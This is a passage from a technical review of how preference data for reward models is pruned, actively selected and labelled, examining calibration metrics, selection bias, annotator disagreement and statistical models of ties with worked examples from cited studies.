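The data came from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, which already excluded the weakest preferences. Lin and colleagues set aside 40,000 of its 160,000 training pairs for reinforcement learning and used the rest for reward models. They trained a pilot model on all the remaining pairs and used it to score those same pairs. They then trained new reward models on the 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of pairs with the largest score gaps, keeping the original ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness data. For comparison,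 they also trained models on random subsets of the same sizes and on the full set. The test set was a random sample of 1,000 pairs, not filtered by gap.

The procedure was repeated with three base models, and each reward model was used to train a chatbot. GPT-4 then compared each chatbot's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The table shows the best win rate for each method and, in brackets, the share of data kept.

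| Base model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

The advantage over random subsets held at nearly every size. But the best results are somewhat inflated, because each is the highest of several win rates measured on 512 examples. A higher win rate also doesn't show better calibration. The filter could have raised win rates just by making the margins larger, which would make reinforcement learning push the chatbot harder, as would a smaller penalty for drifting from its starting point.

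Lin and colleagues justify the filter by arguing mathematically that close pairs bias the training loss. They compare the loss from one recorded label with the average loss over many annotators' votes. Their derivation assumes that the recorded label always marks the response most people prefer. When the label is a single vote, 45% of labels at a gap of 0.2 mark the response fewer people prefer. The two losses then have the same average, so single votes make the loss noisy but don't bias it.

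Their formula doesn't single out close pairs either. For one pair, the squared difference between the two losses is (1 − p)² times the squared gap. If the scores are correct, the product is zero when the gap is zero and largest when the gap is about 1.3. Lin and colleagues focus on the first factor, which shrinks as preferences become stronger, and don't account for how the second grows.

### What "calibrated accuracy" measures

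The Llama 2 reward models had similar test accuracy however Lin and colleagues chose the training data. The measure they call calibrated accuracy rose as the filter removed more close pairs, and fell as random deletion removed more data. They say in their abstract that filtering raised calibrated accuracy on three models, but the article's chart of this measure covers only Llama 2.

They calculate calibrated accuracy from

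$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

where Δ is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other. Bai and colleagues had used this formula to draw the line that a calibrated model's accuracy should follow as the gap grows. Lin and colleagues turn it into a measure of performance. The article doesn't spell out how they combine the test pairs, but the natural reading is that they average the result, which gives the average probability assigned to the chosen response.

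The average probability a model gives the chosen response doesn't measure calibration. A model that is 70% confident on every pair and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. It gives the chosen response a probability of 70% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, so the average is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. The table shows what happens if the model's confidence changes but its rankings stay the same.

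| Confidence | Accuracy | Average probability of the chosen response | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 54% | Underconfident by 10 points |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | Calibrated |
| 84% | 70% | 64% | Overconfident by 14 points |
| 99% | 70% | 70% | Overconfident by 29 points |

The 84% row shows the calibrated model with all its scores doubled. As long as the model is right more than half the time, more confidence always raises the average, so the measure favors extreme overconfidence. If the average rises while accuracy stays the same, this suggests that margins grew, but doesn't show whether they became more accurate.

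Δ could also be the gap between the higher and lower scores, regardless of which response people chose. Calibrated accuracy would then be the model's average confidence, which should equal its actual accuracy. A rise would be an improvement only if the model had been underconfident before, and overconfidence at some confidence levels could cancel out underconfidence at others.

The filter may have improved calibration. Bai and colleagues found that models trained on the same mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, which larger margins could have corrected. But their models were different, and the published results don't include an ECE, a Brier score or a calibration slope that would show whether calibration improved.

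Uncertainty about a single scale factor is unlikely to explain the change. With the Llama 2 pilot's average gap of 1.28 and about 48,000 pairs in even the smallest subsets, the standard error of the scale would be below 0.01. The number of training steps is a more plausible explanation for the random subsets, because a model trained on less data takes fewer steps and its margins have less time to grow. Among the pairs with the largest gaps, the labels may conflict less often, so the margins could grow faster despite the smaller dataset.

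The pilot was trained on the pairs it scored, so the filter may also have depended on the labels. Selecting the pairs with the largest gaps would then keep too many whose labels agree with the pilot's ranking, and inflate the new model's margins. Lin and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations.

### Why the reverse filter failed

In a footnote, Lin and colleagues say that they also tried keeping the smallest gaps first, and that the accuracy of the resulting reward models fell below 50%, but they don't say how far below. A model that guesses would typically score within about 1.6 points of 50% on 1,000 test pairs, so an accuracy of 48% could be chance, while 35% would mean that the model had learned many preferences backwards.

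Accuracy near 50% would not be surprising. In pairs with small gaps, the features the pilot relies on cancel out, so these pairs provide little information about its overall ranking. But a filter that is truly blind to the labels can't make most votes on a given pair favour the response that people like less, so a large reversal would need another explanation.

One possible explanation is that the pilot model had already been trained on the labels. When a label went against the pilot's ranking, that training narrowed the gap between the two responses' scores, so keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps would favour such pairs. If the pilot's ranking was mostly right, a new model trained on many of these pairs could learn to prefer the worse response.

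The strength of this effect depends on how closely the pilot fitted its training labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic dataset, in a different order each time. The models' scores still disagreed with some of the labels they had trained on, so the models hadn't memorised every label. But if a pilot fits its labels even partly, that could change which pairs fall below a cut-off.

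Incorrect labels could also have contributed. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the dataset's label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. The group with the smallest gaps contains only about 100 pairs, so its result is compatible with random labels. GPT-4 also judged helpfulness and harmlessness together, whereas the original annotators had judged one or the other, so some disagreements may reflect different instructions rather than mistakes.

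Alternatively, the model may have learned the wrong feature. Suppose the pilot gives equal weight to length and accuracy. In its closest pairs, the longer response is usually the less accurate one, since otherwise the score gap would be larger. If people give accuracy slightly more weight than the pilot does, the shorter response tends to win these pairs. The new model can then fit them either by rewarding accuracy or by penalizing length. If it learns to penalize length, it will do badly on a test set where longer responses usually win.

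Small gaps may not always cause such a failure. Qi and colleagues recommend training on the pairs with the smallest implicit gaps, although they used different datasets and a different measure of the gap. A direct test would be to split Anthropic's data in half, train a pilot on each half, and score each half with the pilot trained on the other. If the reverse filter then gave an accuracy of about 50% or higher, any large reversal would probably have happened because the original pilot was trained on the labels it scored. If accuracy stayed well below 50%, incorrect labels or misleading features would be more likely causes.

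## Active learning: choosing which comparisons to label

Active learning starts from a pool of pairs that nobody has labelled. The developer trains a reward model on a small starting set and then repeats these steps until the labelling budget runs out:

1. An acquisition rule scores every pair in the pool by how useful its label is likely to be.
2. Annotators label the pair with the highest score, or a batch of high-scoring pairs.
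3. The developer adds the new labels to the training set and updates the model, which changes the scores of the pairs still in the pool.

Active learning can select a much smaller share of the data than the score-based pruning rules described earlier, the strictest of which kept 10%. In the control tasks of *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, the pool held 150,000 pairs, and the simulated annotator labelled eight at the start and 60 more during the loop.

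Unlike some pruning filters, an acquisition rule can't use a pair's label to select it, so the log-odds shift is zero. But its choice can depend on earlier votes, and this can bias what the model learns. Suppose 75% of people prefer long answers to one kind of question, and the rule collects a second vote on that kind only if the first vote went to the short answer. Three times in four, the record is a single vote for the long answer. Otherwise it is one vote each or two votes for the short answer. The long answer's recorded share averages 84%, so a model that learns a separate margin for this kind of question will tend to be overconfident. The error disappears if the model pools many such kinds of question, because 75% of all the votes still favour the long answer.

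### Uncertainty and information gain

The simplest acquisition rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. Entropy expresses this uncertainty in bits:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a reward model's prediction is 1 bit when the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, 0.47 bits when it gives one response a 90% chance, and zero when it gives one a 100% chance. A 50% prediction has the same entropy whether people are evenly split or the model knows too little about the pair.

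Information gain separates the two cases by comparing several models that are all plausible given the labels so far. If model m gives probability $p_m$ and the average over M models is $\bar p$, the gain is

$$\text{information gain} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

This is the amount that one vote is expected to reveal about which model is right. The table shows five pairs and two models.

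| Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling ranks the top three pairs equally. But when both models predict 50%, a vote doesn't help the developer decide which model to trust, because either vote is equally likely under both. If one model predicts 90% and the other 10%, a single vote is strong evidence for one of them.

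A third common rule, disagreement, depends only on which answer each model favours. It scores the 60% and 40% pair as highly as the 90% and 10% pair, although labelling the first pair reveals very little.

Uncertainty sampling collects ties. If people see no difference between two answers, more labels on similar pairs only make the model more certain that each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. The entropy of its prediction stays at the maximum, so uncertainty sampling keeps choosing such pairs. Sampling by information gain moves on to pairs where the models being compared still differ, because the gain falls towards zero as their predictions converge on 50%.

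The selection rule also affects how well the labels determine the scale of the scores. In the earlier example, doubling the scale raised the prediction from 55% to 60% for a close pair and from 88% to 98% for a clear one. If two models differ only by this doubling, uncertainty sampling picks the close pair, because its average prediction has an entropy of 0.98 bits, compared with 0.36 for the clear pair. Information gain picks the clear pair, because a vote on it gives about 18 times as much information about which scale is right.

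### Reweighting actively chosen data

Even if every vote is fair, the labelled pairs are not typical of the pool. An acquisition rule tends to pick hard examples, so the average loss on the labelled examples overstates the loss on the whole pool. Training minimises this average, which gives the hard examples too much influence. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) analyse this bias in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*. They looked at the 15 most-cited papers that cited a well-known study of active learning with neural networks, and found that only two mentioned the bias and neither corrected it.

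Their correction gives more weight to examples that the rule was unlikely to choose. If the pool has N examples, the developer labels M of them, and the rule chose the m-th with probability $q_m$, its weight is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

Under random selection, every weight is 1. With a pool of 1,000 comparisons and a budget of 100 labels, the first comparison chosen has a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be chosen as under random selection, and 4.6 if it was a fifth as likely. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the true loss for a fixed model that did not train on these labels.

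The proof requires every example left in the pool to have a nonzero probability of being chosen. Rules that always take the highest-scoring example break this condition. One remedy is to choose at random some of the time, but the correction can then nearly discard the labels that the rule chose for their usefulness. If the rule chooses at random 10% of the time in the example above, its highest-scoring first choice has a weight of 0.10, and any other first choice has a weight of 9.1. Over the whole run, the few random choices carry more than 90% of the total weight on average.

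A less drastic remedy is to sample examples with probabilities based on their scores, so that high-scoring examples are more likely to be chosen but not certain to be. The weighted average becomes less noisy as these probabilities get closer to being proportional to each example's loss.

The bias doesn't always need correcting. David MacKay noted it in 1992 but dismissed it, arguing that a Bayesian learner can ignore how the examples were chosen. His argument assumes a correctly specified model, as does Ge and colleagues' result on covariate shift.

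When Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to data that followed a curve, the weighted fit had a clearly lower loss on new data. They then trained a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters to classify images of handwritten digits and clothing. The weights removed the bias from the loss estimate, as the mathematics predicts, but networks trained with them performed about the same as those trained without them, or slightly worse.

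This happens because overfitting biases the loss in the opposite direction. A network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low, while choosing hard examples makes it too high. If overfitting lowers the loss by 0.1 and selection raises it by 0.1, the errors cancel, and correcting only for selection brings the overfitting error back. The two biases were similar in size for the digits. For the clothing images, overfitting was much larger, so removing the selection bias made little difference there.

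The same could happen to a reward model's confidence, since overfitting makes margins too large and a surplus of contested pairs reduces them. But the experiments measured loss and accuracy on images, not calibration on preferences. Training for a single pass limits overfitting, which strengthens the case for using the weights. The case is stronger still when the labels are used only to test a finished model, because there is then no overfitting bias for the selection bias to cancel.

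### Selecting for calibration

Uncertainty sampling and information gain both pass over the pairs where the models are most overconfident. Suppose all the models give an answer a 95% chance of winning when only 60% of people prefer it. The entropy of the prediction is 0.29 bits and the information gain is zero, so neither rule selects the pair for labeling.

*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu, 2025) proposes labelling the examples with the largest estimated calibration errors first, using the model's uncertainty to break ties. The error on an unlabelled example is estimated by comparing the model's prediction with the average label of labelled examples that have similar predictions. If the model gives about 90% confidence to a group of labelled examples but is right on only 75% of them, the estimated error at that confidence is 15 points.

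They tested the rule on image classifiers, not reward models. The table gives the average ECE over ten runs, after a quarter of the labelling rounds and at the end. The information-gain column shows results for the BALD method.

| Dataset | Random | Least confident | Information gain | Calibrated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.121 → 0.058 | 0.123 → 0.033 | 0.109 → 0.031 | 0.089 → 0.030 |
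| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.139 → 0.103 | 0.134 → 0.087 | 0.132 → 0.092 | 0.123 → 0.081 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.238 → 0.200 | 0.248 → 0.188 | 0.252 → 0.175 | 0.225 → 0.165 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.338 → 0.287 | 0.345 → 0.278 | 0.338 → 0.272 | 0.329 → 0.261 |

All three active rules ended with a lower ECE than random selection on every dataset. Early on, choosing the least confident examples gave a higher ECE than random selection on three of the four datasets, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Stopping labelling early may therefore give a different result from continuing.

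Most of the improvement in calibration seems to have come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. When a classifier is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the final accuracy was 77.9% with random selection and 81.9% with the new rule. Adding the ECE to each accuracy gives an average confidence of about 98% in both cases. The other three datasets show nearly the same pattern.

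Disagreement among labelers limits how much a reward model can improve its calibration by becoming more accurate. If 60% of people prefer an answer, no model can predict individual votes on that pair correctly more than 60% of the time. A model that gives the answer a 95% chance of being preferred has to lower its confidence to become calibrated.

The estimate of calibration error may also be unreliable, because it uses the same labels that trained the model. A network that has memorised its labels looks well calibrated on them even if it is overconfident on new examples. Bui and colleagues prove an upper bound on the calibration error for unseen data, but the proof assumes that the estimate is unbiased and that training leaves little calibration error on the chosen examples.

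They also compared their rule with standard temperature scaling. They chose the least confident examples, trained on 80% of the labels and used the other 20% to fit the temperature. Accuracy fell because the classifier had less training data, and ECE was worse than with their rule. With a larger labeling budget, holding back a few thousand labels would reduce accuracy less.

### Random and active selection in control tasks

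The closest test on reward models comes from *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, which compares random and active selection for five methods. The models score short clips of simulated robots, a robotic hand twirling a pen, and an agent moving through a maze. A simulated annotator chooses between two clips according to the Bradley-Terry model, so it usually prefers the one with the higher true reward.

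The paper's method, PreferenceEKF, tracks a range of plausible networks instead of a single one. It lets the network's weights vary in only 200 directions and represents the plausible networks as a bell-shaped distribution over those directions. An extended Kalman filter updates this distribution after each label. The method then draws 100 networks from the distribution to calculate the information gain of each remaining pair.

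The other methods represent uncertainty with:

- an ensemble of five separately trained networks;
- dropout in a single network;
- a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around one trained network;
- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many versions of the network's last layer.

PreferenceEKF had the lowest ECE of the five and the second-lowest Brier score, behind the ensemble with active selection. The study plots ECE and Brier scores for both kinds of selection but tabulates the differences between them only for log-likelihood, the negative of log loss. The table shows how much active selection by information gain improved a summary of log-likelihood over the whole labelling run. Positive numbers mean active selection did better.

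| Method | Active minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

These differences reflect both calibration and the ability to rank clips, so they don't show whether active selection improved calibration. PreferenceEKF's predictions were almost as good with random selection, so its low ECE probably came more from how it represents uncertainty than from which pairs it labelled. The ensemble gained the most from active selection.

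The calibration evidence has other weaknesses. The calibration plot's caption describes three runs on a single walking task, but an appendix lists the plot among those that pool all 12 tasks. The reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range. That is harmless if the researchers grouped pairs by the model's confidence in the clip it favoured. If they instead grouped pairs by the probability it gave the clip labelled as preferred, they used the shortcut described earlier, and their ECE figures don't measure calibration, though the Brier score doesn't have this problem.

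Information gain was the best acquisition rule overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy. With disagreement or entropy, active selection no longer beat random selection for PreferenceEKF or last-layer MCMC, the two methods that predicted preferences best. Entropy's weaker results fit the argument that it uses labels on pairs that are uncertain for everyone.

With crowdsourced human labels instead of a simulated annotator, active selection didn't beat random selection for any method, and all the methods predicted the labels poorly. The researchers suggest that the crowd held several conflicting sets of preferences, which a bell-shaped distribution around one reward function can't represent. The reward networks were also much smaller than language models, with two hidden layers of 64 units in the main experiments.

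### Active selection for language models

With language models, a developer can choose which answers to compare as well as which prompts to use. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 language models answer each prompt, and an ensemble of small reward networks predicts a score and a margin of error for every answer. An acquisition rule then selects two answers for a language-model judge to compare.

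One established rule, InfoMax, selects the pair with the widest range of plausible probabilities. A new rule, DeltaUCB, selects the pair in which one answer has the highest plausible chance of beating the other. Suppose the scores in one pair are 1 and 0, each accurate to within 1 point, so the first answer's chance of winning is between 27% and 95%. In a second pair, the scores are 4 and 0, each accurate to within 0.25, so the range is 97.1% to 98.9%. InfoMax selects the first pair because its range is wider, and DeltaUCB selects the second because its upper limit is higher.

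The researchers used each rule to build a dataset from the UltraFeedback prompts, then trained a separate Bradley-Terry reward model on each dataset. They also trained chatbots with DPO. The table shows the improvement on RewardBench 2 over the starting model, which scored 0.290, and the average improvement on four chatbot benchmarks.

| Selection rule | Reward model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
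| InfoMax | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.339 | +0.120 |

Double reverse Thompson sampling, the other new rule, also favours large gaps. It randomly draws a plausible score for each answer, then selects the answers with the highest and lowest scores. Both new rules clearly beat random selection on RewardBench 2. InfoMax did not, because its score differed from that of random selection by less than 0.02, which Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. Two other established rules, designed to find the best answer, did worse than random selection because they often paired two strong answers.

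These results concern accuracy and chatbot performance, not calibration. DeltaUCB's large-gap pairs could improve or worsen calibration. They help set the scale of the scores. But the judge grades each answer separately, and the one with the higher average grade is labelled as better, so the labels on these pairs may almost never favour the weaker answer. This could make the reward model overconfident about human votes.

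Active selection also saved less labelling for reward models than for chatbots. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match training on the complete dataset. Chatbots trained on only 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs. On the Skywork prompts, the original hand-curated pairs still produced better reward models than any of the active rules.

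*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports no consistent advantage for active learning over random selection in online DPO, where the chatbot being trained generates the answers for each new round of comparisons. The active rule selected the prompts with the most varied answers, as measured by entropy, and then the pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps. Its gains in win rate were negligible across chatbots with up to 7 billion parameters and several automated judges. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

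Oh and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's own answers are informative enough for a random sample to work well. This may partly explain why their results differ from those of ActiveUltraFeedback, where the answers came from 30 models of very different quality and choosing among them could help more. However, Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule and trained no separate reward model. They measured win rates and accuracy on general benchmarks, so their results don't show whether the implicit rewards were calibrated.

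Active selection did help in one unstable case. Training the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless with random selection reduced its benchmark accuracy by an average of 12 points with one judge and 10 with another, and results varied greatly between runs. With active selection, accuracy barely changed. The larger losses came from a few runs in which the chatbot collapsed. Some chatbots in the study had win rates above 70% despite losing more than 10 points of benchmark accuracy.

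## How pruning changes a reward model's treatment of ties

A plain Bradley-Terry model predicts 50% for a pair whenever the two scores are equal, which can happen in three situations. In a tie, the answers are equally good and people don't mind which one they get, as when both name the right capital city in slightly different words. In a split of taste, people do mind but disagree, as when half strongly prefer a long answer about necklaces and half a short one. In the third situation, the model has too little data to predict which answer people prefer. For example, nearly everyone would choose the first of two answers about inheritance law, but the training data contained few legal questions.

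A developer should handle ties, split tastes and missing knowledge differently. If two answers are tied, a chatbot can give either. If people's tastes differ, it may do better to ask the user what they want. More labels help when the reward model lacks knowledge, and sampling by information gain targets this case.

If annotators have to choose an answer, their votes look the same for ties as for pairs on which tastes are evenly split. They choose more or less at random between two equally good answers, so three annotators disagree on about 75% of ties, the same rate as when tastes are evenly split. A filter that deletes unanimous pairs therefore keeps the same share of both. Annotators can show the difference only if they are allowed to call a tie or say how strongly they prefer an answer.

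### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets with this extra information. In MultiPref, annotators could declare a tie or mark one answer as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

In this analysis, a pair is diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. Preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The clearest cases of split taste are strongly diverging pairs, where some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. These made up 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

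The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to draw up ten categories of cause, and three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each. A pair could have several causes. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting accounted for 20% and 32%, and ambiguous prompts for 20% and 22%. The three labellers agreed only moderately on the causes, so these percentages are rough.

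Errors in the answers contributed to the disagreement in 14% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Some of these disagreements probably arose because one annotator noticed a mistake that another missed. More careful labelling could turn such pairs into clear preferences, but it would not resolve disagreements about length.

The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, which is the reverse of unanimity pruning. Zhang and colleagues restored those pairs, increasing the dataset from about 10,000 pairs to 12,000.

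### Confidence on ties and on split pairs

Zhang and colleagues' Bradley-Terry models were more confident on agreed preferences, where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, when trained on majority labels than when trained on per-vote labels. The table also gives their confidence on agreed ties, which most annotators called a tie, and on diverging pairs, using 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The figures for diverging pairs come from the first version of the paper, whose other Bradley-Terry results match the published ones.

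| Pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, per-vote labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, per-vote labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preferences | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Agreed ties | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Strongly diverging | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

All four models were less confident on ties than on agreed preferences. The figures measure confidence in whichever answer the model scores higher, so they can't fall below 50%. Even small random errors in the scores keep the average above 50%. The 58% on MultiPref ties corresponds to a typical score margin of only about 0.3.

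On diverging pairs, however, the MultiPref models were about as confident as on agreed preferences. When four annotators vote and each answer gets at least one vote, neither answer can get more than 75% of the votes. Yet on the strongly diverging pairs, the model trained on majority labels gave the answer it scored higher a probability of 82%.

Part of this apparent overconfidence comes from choosing test pairs by their votes, as with the pruned test sets described earlier. But a perfect model's average confidence would still be lower on split pairs than on unanimous ones. Suppose 60% of people agree on half the pairs in a dataset and 90% agree on the other half. A model that predicts both figures correctly averages 84% confidence on pairs where four annotators agree and 69% where they split. That gap is about 15 points, compared with one point or less for the MultiPref models and three or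 four points for the HelpSteer2 models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small margin identifies strongly diverging pairs. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a strongly diverging pair has a smaller margin than another pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Per-vote labels didn't help, because they lowered confidence on every kind of pair, not just those where people disagreed.

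In the three-annotator example, unanimity pruning cancels the inflation caused by majority labels only if the network can distinguish clear pairs from contested ones. The AUROC results suggest that ordinary reward models mostly can't.

Language models used as judges also had difficulty telling diverging pairs from agreed preferences. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner in 73% of agreed preferences, 43% of agreed ties and 74% of diverging pairs. A developer who deletes pairs that a judge decides firmly, on the assumption that they are easy, would therefore delete diverging pairs about as often as agreed preferences. Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving diverging pairs out of benchmarks that rely on such judges. That may make chatbot rankings fairer, but a calibration test without those pairs would not detect any overconfidence on them.

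### A spread for every answer

A reward model can distinguish ties from disagreements between annotators if it predicts a range of opinions. Zhang and colleagues trained one that gives each answer a mean score and a variance. The difference between two answers' scores then follows a bell curve, and each annotator's opinion is a draw from that curve. A draw within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 from zero as a slight preference, and one farther away as a significant preference. The table shows two pairs whose answers have equal means, so a model without variances would predict a 50% preference for each answer in both pairs.

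| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 62% |

This model identified strongly diverging pairs better than the plain models did, with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted votes just as accurately. Both AUROCs are still closer to chance (0.5) than to reliable detection.

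The model learns the spread from the distribution of votes on each pair. If a developer deletes unanimous pairs first, few examples of a narrow spread remain, so the model would probably overestimate how much people disagree, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### Two models of ties

A simpler extension of Bradley-Terry adds a tie as a third outcome. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. Both convert each score r to a strength, λ = eʳ, so a margin of 1.10 between two scores makes one answer about three times as strong as the other.

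Davidson's model, from 1970, gives

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B + \nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B + \nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}$$

where ν controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues write 2ν in place of ν, so their parameter is half as large. Davidson wanted the odds of A winning against B winning to equal the ratio of their strengths, with or without ties. He also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning.

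Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, starts from perception. Annotators can't detect a difference below some threshold, and call a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than that. If θ is e raised to the threshold, then

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \theta\lambda_B}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2-1)\,\lambda_A\lambda_B}{(\lambda_A + \theta\lambda_B)(\lambda_B + \theta\lambda_A)}$$

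The chance that A wins is the Bradley-Terry formula with log θ subtracted from the margin. With ν at 1 and θ at 2, both models give equally good answers a one-in-three chance of a tie. They differ when A is three times as strong as B:

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Odds for A without the ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 52.3% | 30.2% | 17.4% | 3.0 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 14.3% | 4.2 |

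Suppose response A's true reward margin over response B is log 3, or 1.10. If annotators follow Davidson's model, a developer can delete every tie and a Bradley-Terry model will still learn that margin. If they follow Rao and Kupper's model with the tie parameter θ at 2, the remaining votes favour A by 4.2 to 1, and the learned margin is 1.44. Deleting ties then inflates small margins by a larger proportion than large ones. At the same θ, a true margin of 0.2 grows by a third, to 0.27, while a margin of 3 grows by a fifth, to 3.62, so dividing every margin by one constant can't restore them all.

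Even these larger margins are calibrated only for annotators who express a preference, so a developer who uses them to estimate how many people actively prefer A will overestimate. A model trained without ties gives A an 81% chance under Rao and Kupper's assumptions and 75% under Davidson's, but the true shares of people who prefer A are 60% and 52%.

A developer who has kept the ties can check which model fits by grouping similar pairs and dividing the square of each group's tie rate by the product of its two win rates. The result should be the same for every quality gap under Davidson's model, but fall as the gap widens under Rao and Kupper's. With θ at 2, Rao and Kupper's model gives 1 for equally good answers, 0.77 at a strength ratio of 3 and 0.39 at a ratio of 9.

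### Deleting decisive votes and keeping ties

Some filters do the opposite and delete decisive votes, which pick one answer over the other, while keeping ties. Suppose a developer deletes half of the decisive votes at random. In Davidson's model, this halves the weight of both wins relative to ties, which is the same as doubling ν. The odds between A and B stay the same, but if ν was 1, the chance of a tie between two equally good answers rises from 1/3 to 1/2. A model trained on these votes would overestimate the chance of a tie on every pair.

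A unanimity filter deletes decisive votes less evenly, mainly from clear pairs. Its effect also depends on what counts as unanimous. One version deletes only pairs for which every annotator chose the same answer. A stricter version also deletes pairs that every annotator called a tie. The table shows the share of votes that are ties when three annotators vote independently according to Davidson's model with ν = 1.

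| Strength ratio | Before filtering | Same-answer pairs deleted | Unanimous ties deleted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 36.0% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 28.6% | 35.3% | 33.3% |
| 16 | 19.0% | 34.2% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 9.0% | 33.5% | 33.3% |

Before filtering, the tie rate falls as the quality gap between the two answers widens, and a model learns from this pattern to tell ties from clear preferences. Filtering removes nearly all of the pattern, and the stricter version removes all of it. When A is much better than B, the few annotators who don't choose A are more likely to call a tie than to choose B, so the split panels that survive filtering mostly have two votes for A and one tie.

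If t is the tie rate before the stricter filter, the rate afterwards is

$$\frac{1+t}{3(1+t/\nu^2)}$$

This is one third for every t when ν is 1. When ν is 2, the unfiltered rate falls from 50% for equally good answers to almost zero for very unequal ones, while the filtered rate falls only from 44% to 33%. A reward model with a tie outcome, trained on the surviving votes, would predict ties about a third of the time for pairs that almost everyone finds easy. This result is a calculation that assumes annotators vote independently and follow Davidson's model.

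A filter that depends only on the answers leaves the tie rate for each pair unchanged. But if it deletes pairs with small score gaps, it removes most of the ties, and the model has to estimate the tie rate for equally good answers from pairs whose answers differ greatly in quality.

### The Ties score of RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a direct test of how reward models score equally good answers. The test uses 102 prompts that each have many correct answers, which the researchers wrote with some help from AI models. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones.

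The score combines two criteria. Every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. Malik and colleagues call the result a weighted score, but their paper doesn't give the weights.

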